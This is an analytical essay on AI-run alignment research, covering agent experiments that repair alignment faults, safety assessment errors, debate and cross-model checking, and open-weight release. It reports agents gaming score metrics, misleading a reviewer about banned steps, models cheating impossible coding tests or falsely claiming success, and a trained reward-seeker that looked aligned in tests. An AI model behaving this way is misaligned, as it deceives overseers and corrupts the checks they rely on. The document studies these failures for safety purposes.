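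Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones when the team tried to block them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team detected and disqualified entries that used them. The team used the chat task for the main contest because it was harder to game. In mathematics and coding, some of the tricks also worked on the harder questions that the team had set aside to test whether methods generalised, so that test would not have exposed them.

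The researchers then applied the two best chat methods to mathematics and coding. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline for coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 using its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. Its announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, the method had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how the 0.97 method would do on a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out enough of Sonnet 4's existing knowledge about the examples, and warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular data and models.

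### Repairing ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents repair ten faults that other researchers could already measure. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one processor. Another AI system read the code and blocked any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

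The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one each method closed on three to five benchmarks, then combined these shares into a score using a geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero, instead of the 60% an ordinary average would give. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The table gives the best result for each fault and how much larger the model was when they retested a leading method.

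| Alignment failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised | 67% | 1.8 times |
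| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
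| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer to agree with the user | 26% | 2 times |

The repairs generalised beyond particular tests. On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The improvements also held on the larger models, including one for deception that was 4.5 times the size of the original, though it still had only about nine billion parameters. When the agents worked with a single benchmark, their methods did not generalise, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

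The best evidence comes from Petri, an automated audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, because the researchers had not used its results to choose the methods. In audits of one, three and five turns, the repaired models did better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and length, and the same was true of the larger models.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience and up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of these faults, no human idea improved the score while passing the check on general abilities, so the agents had no valid human score to beat. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to overtake the best valid human idea.

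However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, compared with 20% for the human proposals. But the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one, so their advantage may come largely from the number of ideas they can test. That is still useful, and Leike hoped for it in 2022, when he asked what the best of a million machine-generated ideas would look like.

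The two studies differ on how much human direction helps. In the April study, the agents did much better when people gave each one a different, vague starting point, because otherwise they all settled on similar ideas. In the August study, 30 runs that each began with a researcher's specific idea did no better than 30 runs without one. The type of direction may explain the difference, or the later agents may have needed less direction. In both studies, people chose the problem and the way to measure success, which were probably their most important contributions.

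Cheating was less of a problem in August. A monitor confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and none of these became a reported result. In most cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned step. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating but warns that this may not hold for future models.

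Chen and colleagues also tried something close to one step of the bootstrapping plan. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

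The result is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on the audit, which had been an independent check in the main experiments. People had also chosen the faults and the audit. The trial therefore tested whether a weaker model can help align a stronger one, but not whether people could rely on the weaker model to judge if the stronger one was safe.

The studies show that agents can improve alignment scores when people have supplied a good measure. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and their checks could have missed damage to other abilities. A new or very rare fault has no benchmark, so agents would have no score to improve. Scheming is not among the ten faults. The deception benchmarks measure whether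 a model states falsehoods under pressure, and a scheming model that is waiting to act could score perfectly on them.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI helps developers build still better AI. In the safety loop, people use AI they can use safely to help them handle more capable AI safely, and the more capable AI then gives them better help. He considers alignment research the most important part of the safety loop, but AI could also strengthen cybersecurity, forecast risks or help countries verify an agreement to slow down.

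The relative speed of the loops matters more than the speed of either. Suppose the most capable AI scores 100 on some scale, people know how to handle systems up to 120, and both numbers rise by 10 a year. If AI assistance then raises capability growth to 30 a year while safety still improves by 10, the 20-point margin disappears after one year. If AI also raises safety growth to 25, the margin lasts four years, and at 30 or more it never runs out. Developers could also preserve the margin by limiting capability growth to what safety research could match. Carlsmith calls these two solutions outpacing and restraining the capability loop.

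Anthropic's studies suggest that the safety loop can already run quickly for some faults. An agent that can test a repair in half an hour can try hundreds of ideas. But Chen and colleagues expect harder faults may appear only when agents work for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Like Lermen, they worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability. Improvements in agents that write code and run experiments also help capability research, so faster alignment work doesn't by itself mean that alignment is catching up with capability.

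Carlsmith thinks the best time to use AI for safety may be a "sweet spot" when it is capable enough to help enormously but cannot overpower humanity, given people's precautions. If developers can slow down for only a limited time, he would rather they do it then than earlier, when AI could help less. He isn't sure that such a period will exist or last long. Reaching it would also be risky, because the same systems could be used to accelerate capability research.

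### The argument that AI help is unavoidable

Leike saw in 2022 that a system able to do alignment research might advance AI capability even faster, because much of the daily work in experimental alignment research is the same as in other machine learning. He answered that machine learning research would probably be automated anyway, so building an alignment researcher would not change the overall pace. Carlsmith adds that, with machine learning research automated, alignment researchers working without AI would probably run out of time unless the problem turned out to be easy or developers held capability back substantially.

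This is a good argument for using AI in alignment research once AI is speeding up capability research, as it now is, but a weaker one for a company's decision to automate capability research. Leike was predicting what the whole field would do. When OpenAI makes a similar argument in 2026, its own target for March 2028 is part of the automation that makes AI help with alignment necessary. OpenAI could reply that its competitors would continue without it, but that claim needs its own evidence. OpenAI itself accepts that the possible benefits for alignment do not show that rapid recursive self-improvement is desirable.

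Some people reject the argument because they expect AI to remain unhelpful or unsafe for alignment research until people make radical progress without it. Carlsmith says MIRI's leaders go further and think that even unaided human researchers are not capable enough. On that view, the world would need a long pause while people found ways to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith replies that it would be foolish to give up the most powerful tool available before seriously trying to use it. He also calls it the most dangerous tool, and thinks restraint is extremely important even if automated alignment research works.

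Anthropic's agents produced useful repairs using mostly familiar methods, which is evidence against the claim that AI cannot help with alignment research without radical progress first. The results are much weaker evidence that such help will remain safe. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and an agent that tried harder could manipulate the evaluations or tamper with the scoring.

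## How AI-run alignment research could mislead the people relying on it

Scheming AI agents could sabotage the alignment research they do, perhaps by weakening a test that their successor would otherwise fail. Honest agents could fail to find a way to align the next model. They could also produce a convincing but incorrect safety assessment, and the developer would then release a dangerously misaligned model, believing it was safe.

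Honest error is the hardest of these failures to notice. If the agents find no solution, the developer knows it and can stop. If they sabotage the research, investigators can look for evidence of deception in their reasoning, internal computations and records. But agents that believe their own mistaken conclusion would pass even a perfect lie detector, and human reviewers inclined to make the same mistake wouldn't object.

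Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the bootstrapping plan, in which each generation of agents helps to align the next, could fail because of unintentional errors alone. Their argument applies even if a developer has established that its first agents are not scheming.

### How sound research could add up to a wrong assessment

The research must produce an overall safety assessment of the next agent, which could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. The developer needs the assessment to show a low risk of scheming and to be calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the models assessed as having a 1% risk would be scheming. If the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment must cover whether people will be able to judge that agent's work.

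Bowkis and colleagues' next premise is that producing such an assessment requires fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. Measuring alignment is one such task, because researchers have to judge how well proxies such as honesty tests measure it.

That decision can be hard, as the test results for GPT-6 Astra show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. But in the UK institute's simulations, Astra attempted a full attack on an outsider more often than Sol did. The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, although each drew on a real incident from July 2026. Somebody has to judge which test is the better guide, and no benchmark can score that judgement. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that an absence of observed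 failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Combining the evidence is also a fuzzy task, because several results may depend on the same doubtful assumption. Deciding which lines of research deserve more effort is another.

Bowkis and colleagues infer that safety assessments will contain unnoticed mistakes, whoever writes them. A single study may reach the wrong conclusion, or the assessment may overstate what sound studies prove together. A developer that wrongly clears a scheming model may not be able to correct the mistake, so AI agents would have to make these judgements reliably on the first attempt.

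That last step is too strong for the first few generations of agents, because a developer could probably survive their mistakes and learn from them. The step is more convincing when applied to the first agent people might be unable to stop. By the time that agent exists, a developer following the plan would have handed over much of the research.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to find than human ones

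Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that reviewers will find AI mistakes harder to catch than human ones:

1. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones people tend to miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
3. Copies of a model share parameters, training data and training methods, so they tend to go wrong together.
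4. Agents produce far more research, which means more mistakes to find, more hidden links between results and more pressure to review quickly.
5. A way to align superintelligence might rest on arguments that people can't follow.

Some of these reasons have better support than others. Human researchers also write to please referees and funders, so the pressure for approval differs only in degree. Anthropic's April study gives some support to the idea that AIs make unfamiliar mistakes, since nobody on the team had predicted the tricks the agents used to raise their scores. The worry that AIs will make arguments humans can't understand is still conjecture. All five reasons would matter more if agents began to invent the measures of alignment, because a flaw in a measure would affect every later study that relied on it.

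Bowkis and colleagues cite two examples of errors in current models, both from April 2026 and both on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

Such figures also vary between models and depend heavily on the test's instructions and its definition of deception. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* notes that GPT-5.4 had lied in only 7% of samples. According to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, the rate for Opus 4.7 fell to 12.5% when its instructions told it not to cheat. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition of deception cut GPT-5's rate on impossible coding tasks from 57% to 2.1%.

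Misbehaviour is much rarer in ordinary work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. One of OpenAI's examples was making up research results. At that rate, a research programme of 100,000 tasks would include about 250 with serious misbehaviour. But these figures include only errors that somebody caught, so they can't show how many reviewers miss.

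### Ten tests with one shared flaw

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming and gives it ten tests. A harmless model always passes, while a scheming model has a 30% chance of passing each test. The model passes all ten.

If 100 of 1,000 such models are scheming and the tests are independent, the expected number of scheming models that pass all ten is 100 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006. All 900 harmless models pass every test, so the chance that a model with ten passes is scheming is about one in 1.5 million.

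Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that one shared flaw makes all ten tests miss scheming. On average, about ten of the 100 scheming models then pass every test, alongside the 900 harmless ones. About 1.1% of the models that pass (10 of 910) are scheming, nearly 17,000 times the earlier figure.

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
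|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 10 | less than one in a million | 1.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1.1% |

If the tests may share a flaw, the first three provide most of the benefit, and even a hundred can't bring the risk below 1.1%. The developer can lower it further only by reducing the chance of a shared flaw, and halving that chance roughly halves the remaining risk.

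An experiment at Anthropic shows what such a flaw might look like. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model in 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulations, it became willing to do serious harm for a high score. Yet it appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader to satisfy, so a developer could have repeated such tests without finding the problem. Anthropic also acknowledges that its real pre-release audits did not lead it to expect misalignment as severe as its models showed in the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in 2026.

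The papers in a body of research could share a flawed assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how a model forms its character. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail. Papers can also suddenly come to share a flaw. If the next agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will stop being reliable evidence at the same time.

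A developer could base its assessment on a few key papers, but then it would have to trust whoever chose them, which might be an AI agent. Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and these could help account for the links researchers know about. The 10% in the calculation is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the chance that a set of alignment tests shares a flaw.

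### Teams of agents that check less

Agents may also miss a problem because it falls outside the task each was given. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight coders running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

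With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and about 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a developer can't assume that a model that works safely in a team on one task will do so on another.

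The researchers used another model to read the transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the gap on the news task less well.

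Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one coder in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's work. This brought most teams close to the single agent's results, though teams running on Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the news task.

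Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, and none of the tasks was alignment research. But a large alignment programme would divide its work among many more agents, and could easily leave none of them responsible for checking whether the overall assessment is right. Making one agent responsible for this should help, although that agent would still be a copy of the same model and could share the others' blind spots.

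### Whether people could find the mistakes

Jan Leike, who proposed an early version of the plan, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that researchers could understand the work of a model as good at alignment research as they are, because alignment is their own field. He adds that researchers can already measure progress in much of alignment. Where they can't, agents could try many ideas, filter the results and replicate the most interesting ones many times.

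Repeating an experiment would expose a lucky result, but a model that misinterprets the experiment once will probably do so again. A reader's comment on Leike's essay similarly objects that a field relying on one model, or a few similar ones, loses much of science's ability to correct itself, which depends on separate groups making different mistakes and criticising one another.

Defenders of the plan can also reply that human research is no better. Human experts have defended wrong theories for decades, and human reviewers share biases too. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, so the disagreement is about whether people miss more mistakes in AI research than in human research, which nobody has measured. Researchers could plant similar flaws in both kinds of work and ask safety experts to find them without knowing which studies were faulty. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes a similar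 blind test, but its author now thinks the test mostly doesn't work in its current form. Even if AI research proved as reliable as human research, both might be too unreliable to justify releasing a system that nobody could stop.

### Training on checkable tasks and dividing up hard ones

Agents might learn good judgement from tasks that people can check and then apply it to tasks that people can't. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would learn enough about honesty to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict something other than honesty. And to confirm that its skill has carried over, people would have to judge the new tests, which is the task they found difficult.

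Leike reports that Anthropic has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its research on helping people supervise AI focused on them for much of 2025. Researchers have yet to show that practice on easier tasks improves an agent's judgement on hard questions whose answers are already known. For such a test, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that specialists can answer and other people can't, or research completed too recently for the model to have seen it in training.

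Scalable oversight instead uses AI to help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided, often by dividing a hard judgement into easier ones. One method is debate, in which a critic challenges an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Adding a critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers, and had no significant effect in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims.

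A computer could check every answer in that study, and Elasky and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the benefit extends to fuzzier tasks. In alignment research, a judge might have to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately faulty model reveals about a much larger one. Experts could hear both sides and still disagree. The judge would then have to combine many such answers, each a probability and some correlated. Bowkis and colleagues think no existing method does this satisfactorily. A debater could also mislead the judge by how it framed true evidence, a problem that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines.

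### Cross-checking by other models and people

Developers could ask models from different companies to check one another, since their mistakes should be less alike. How much this helps depends on how often each checker is wrong and how closely their mistakes match. If two checkers each accept a fraction *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their mistakes is *ρ*, both will accept a fraction *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) of them.

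If two AI checkers each accept 20% of flawed research and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept 4% of it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal computations. If the checkers' mistakes were correlated to the same degree, using checkers from different families instead of the same one would lower the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each checker's error rate would lower it from 9.8% to 4.2%, even if both came from the same family.

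Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit in practice. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family, compared with 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second method of reading the models' internals, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

Larger panels of models also provide less evidence than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine provided only about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong at once on 5.1% of the questions, which would almost never happen if their mistakes were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) presents evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more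 capable, so the problem may get worse. These studies tested models on individual claims or answers, so the correlation could be higher or lower when models review safety research.

Human teams are a valuable check because their mistakes are more likely to differ from an AI's. But they can read only a small part of what thousands of agents write, and nobody knows how often they would find a subtle flaw.

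### Spending AI labour on safety or capability

Developers can use the same agents to make AI safer or more capable. Carlsmith worries that fast AI labour will greatly speed up capability research while safety work still has to wait for people, who are slow and scarce.

The need for human checking could encourage developers to favour capability research over alignment research. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents and enough reviewers to check the alignment work of 100. If it assigned another 400 agents to alignment, much of their work would go unchecked. If it assigned them to capability research, benchmarks would quickly show which ideas worked. The company could end up using most of its agents for capability research without anyone deciding that safety mattered less.

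It could instead use some of the extra agents to attack existing safety results, look for assumptions those results share, and make the evidence easier for people to judge. In the ten-test example, an eleventh test of the same kind would be almost worthless, but agents that found and removed a shared flaw could greatly reduce the risk. People would still need a way to check that the agents had removed it.

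AI labour is already valuable to alignment researchers. Leike reports an informal poll from around November 2025 in which managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, the amount of AI labour a developer devotes to safety could make a large difference. Yet OpenAI's plans for its automated researcher don't reserve any share of the work for alignment.

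## Open release and public scrutiny as a route to safety

A company and its AI agents may overlook the same mistakes, and outsiders might catch some of them. Some visions of abundance base their safety assumptions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Proponents argue that if everybody can inspect a model, many people will find its faults and fix them.

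The idea comes from software. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond (1997) tried to explain how several thousand part-time volunteers around the world had built Linux, a first-rate operating system. His best-known answer was "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He puts it more carefully in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, where he says that if a project has enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

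Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, applied the idea to AI in his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024). He argued that open models should be safer than closed ones because they are more transparent and many people can scrutinise them. He included unintentional harm in this argument, even catastrophic damage that nobody running the AI system wanted. On this view, public scrutiny would help with misalignment as well as ordinary bugs.

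### Meta's position since 2025

A year later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but he expected "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He no longer argued that openness would make the models safer. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls it a clean break from Llama, Meta's earlier family of open models, though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow.

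In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he repeats the many-eyes argument only for cybersecurity, where he says widely deployed open-source systems have proven more secure. His general case for safety now rests on a balance of power between many people with capable AI agents. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta opened the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, at the same time and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them.

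Meta has since decided case by case. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, under a licence with limited commercial terms. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model extra safety training because the weights are open, and that the model met the release thresholds in the company's risk framework. An earlier version of that framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

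Meta keeps its strongest model closed. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) notes that Muse Spark Open is less capable than Muse Wonder, which Meta had released three days earlier with closed weights. If public scrutiny were what made models safe, the strongest model would need it most, though Meta may have commercial reasons for keeping that model closed. Meta also published the weights of Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report, so outsiders could not check the complete safety case until after the release, which Meta could not reverse.

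### From source code to a repaired model

Raymond explains that users who can't see the source code tend to report only symptoms, leaving out important background and seldom giving a reliable way to reproduce the bug. A tester who can read the code may be able to name the faulty line, and a quick look at that line is often enough to fix the bug. A small core group accepts the fix and releases a new version. The testers hardly need to talk to one another, so a project can have hundreds of them without the delays that slow down a large team of programmers.

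Each of these steps works less well for an open-weight model. Programmers write source code partly for other people to follow, but training isn't designed to make parameters understandable. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and a single one has no meaning by itself. Interpretability researchers can identify some of the computations inside a model, but most people who download one are in much the same position as Raymond's users without source code. Unlike customers of a hosted model, however, they can keep running exactly the same version, so they can at least show others how to reproduce a fault.

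Finding the cause of a fault is harder still. A fault can depend on billions of parameters at once, and its origin may not be in the downloaded file. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery to its use of users' ratings in training. If the weights had been public, outsiders could have measured the flattery, but they would have needed OpenAI's training records to find that cause. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta offers the weights and software for running them but doesn't mention the training data.

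A programmer can often correct one line of code without changing anything else, but repairing a model usually means training it further, which may unintentionally change other behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had to reject some of their agents' repairs for this reason. Outsiders can retrain an open model, and retraining a small one is cheap, but they can't easily combine their results. A software project can usually accept two programmers' fixes to different lines, whereas two people who retrain separate copies of a model produce two different models, and somebody would have to test any mixture of them from scratch. Raymond rephrases his maxim as "Debugging is parallelizable," which for open-weight models is true of looking for faults but much less true of repairing them.

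The last step is getting people to use the repaired version. Nobody can recall copies already downloaded. The same is true of ordinary software, but the owner of an insecure server usually wants the repair because they are the one at risk. Somebody who wants a model's help with an attack would rather keep the version with weaker safeguards. People can also remove the safeguards from an open model. In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI said that anyone planning to share weights should consider how a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Meta reports strong safeguards for Muse Spark Open, but its announcement gives no results for copies that others have retrained.

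Open models do better in this comparison when the fault is misalignment, because an honest user doesn't want a deceptive agent either. But that user still has to learn about the fault, and the developer can't help much if the model runs on the user's own machine. Meta says Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, which is good for privacy but leaves Meta with no record of what such a copy does. OpenAI had the whole record of what its long-running model did, but each user of an open model sees only a small part of the evidence and doesn't have to share it.

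### Software's own record

Even for software, publishing code doesn't guarantee that anybody will read it. In April 2014, security researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that a large share of the world's web servers used to encrypt traffic. A missing length check let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. The faulty code had been public for about two years. Once somebody found the flaw, the rest of Raymond's process worked well, and the OpenSSL project published a small fix on the day of the disclosure.

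Raymond's careful wording requires a large group of testers and co-developers, and OpenSSL had very few people working on its code despite its huge number of users. Heartbleed therefore doesn't refute him, but it does show that public access alone doesn't create such a group. Robert Glass objects, in *Facts and Fallacies about Software Engineering*, that even when reviewers are willing, only the first two to four are useful, and any more find bugs at a much lower rate.

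Raymond's best evidence for his maxim is Linux itself. He argues that if the maxim were false, a system so complex, changed by so many people, should at some point have collapsed under undiscovered bugs. Linux's reliability shows that open development can work, but not how much of that reliability came from having many people look for bugs. As a precaution, Torvalds also numbered the versions so that users could stay on the last stable one or accept more bugs in return for new features.

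When Raymond was working out his maxim, Torvalds told him that finding a problem was a bigger challenge than understanding and fixing it. AI could reverse this, because agents that search code continuously might report flaws faster than a project's few maintainers can fix them and test the fixes.

Those maintainers would at least be working with readable code that they know well. If AI agents found 5,000 faults in an open-weight model, its developer would have a harder job, because it would have to remove them by retraining and then check that no repair had undone another. More reviewers, whether human or AI, would mainly find more faults to fix.

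### What open weights make possible

The clearest safety benefit of open weights is that they allow research people can't do through a chat window. In Anthropic's August experiment, the agents repeatedly retrained Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. To reduce sycophancy, they mostly trained the model on its own answers that did not flatter the user. Anthropic says they obtained cleaner examples through activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal computations while it writes. Doing the same requires access to the model's parameters. Comparing the internals of models from different families, as Gorbett and colleagues did, would also be much harder if every developer had to give permission first.

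Open weights also let other people repeat an experiment. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model, which prevents outsiders from checking earlier findings about it, but a downloaded copy stays the same. Anthropic has published the harness (the software the agents worked in) for its August experiment. Another team can use it with the public benchmarks and the same open model to rerun the repairs and look for mistakes. Outside teams can't rerun the trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 helped align an early version of Opus 4.8, because only Anthropic has that version.

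The harness also shows that safety researchers do not have to choose between openness and secrecy. Anthropic shared a method that others can use to align their own models, without sharing a frontier model. Outsiders may well improve the method, but they will not learn from it whether Anthropic's own models are safe, which is what outside scrutiny was supposed to reveal under the many-eyes argument.

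Zuckerberg's strongest argument for openness is about spreading power, and has little to do with finding faults. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Some of Meta's fiercest opponents share his worry about concentrated power. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that says it has worked to destroy Meta's business structure, calls open-source AI vital for defending against a future in which "oligarchs control everything".

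Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity. He expects that if everyone had a superintelligence for security, people would use it to harden every system. He points out that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. Lehane, whose company mostly sells access to closed models, also says open ones can help improve cybersecurity. But the argument depends on defenders being able to repair flaws about as fast as attackers can find them, which may not be possible for systems whose owners are slow to install updates.

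Releasing weights for download doesn't by itself spread power evenly, because people also need computers to run the models. Zuckerberg accepts this, and warns that a self-improving AI with only a fraction of the world's computing power might become more powerful than everybody else combined. He proposes that Meta and other companies build enormous amounts of computing power and devote most of it to people's own goals. Even if anyone could download the models, this would depend on how those companies chose to use their data centres.

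### The lag between open and closed models

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general capability. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released in April, scores 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. The margins of error for these two models overlap, so the lag between any particular pair is only approximate. The average gap in score between the best open and closed models was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Open models therefore look more than four months behind when measured against OpenAI's own progress.

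The lag weakens the argument from public scrutiny because the open models that the public can study are behind the frontier. At the recent pace of flagship releases, the best open model trails by roughly one or two generations. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, that open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. A fault that emerges only at the frontier will appear first in a closed model, where outsiders can't look for it in the weights. They can learn about it from open models only if lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

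Faster research could widen the gap between open and closed models. If capability began to double every two months and open models stayed four months behind, closed models would handle tasks four times as long as open models could, instead of twice as long. But the lag might also shrink, since Zuckerberg says rivals copy innovations within months.

A short lag also limits what closed developers can achieve by being careful. A company can put safeguards around a dangerous capability, but at the average lag anyone can download a comparable model about four months later. Lehane uses Greg Brockman's phrase "defenders window" for the limited period in which people can use frontier AI to strengthen critical systems before powerful offensive capabilities become widespread. Four months is a short window; Anthropic took longer than that to discover its January case of unauthorised access, and by then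 an open model as capable as the one responsible would probably have been available.

Several developers now supply strong open models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, Chinese companies would have more than 20 open-weight models better than the best Western ones. The French company Mistral had also announced a strong model, Large 4, by mid-October, though Lambert notes that its weights were not out yet.

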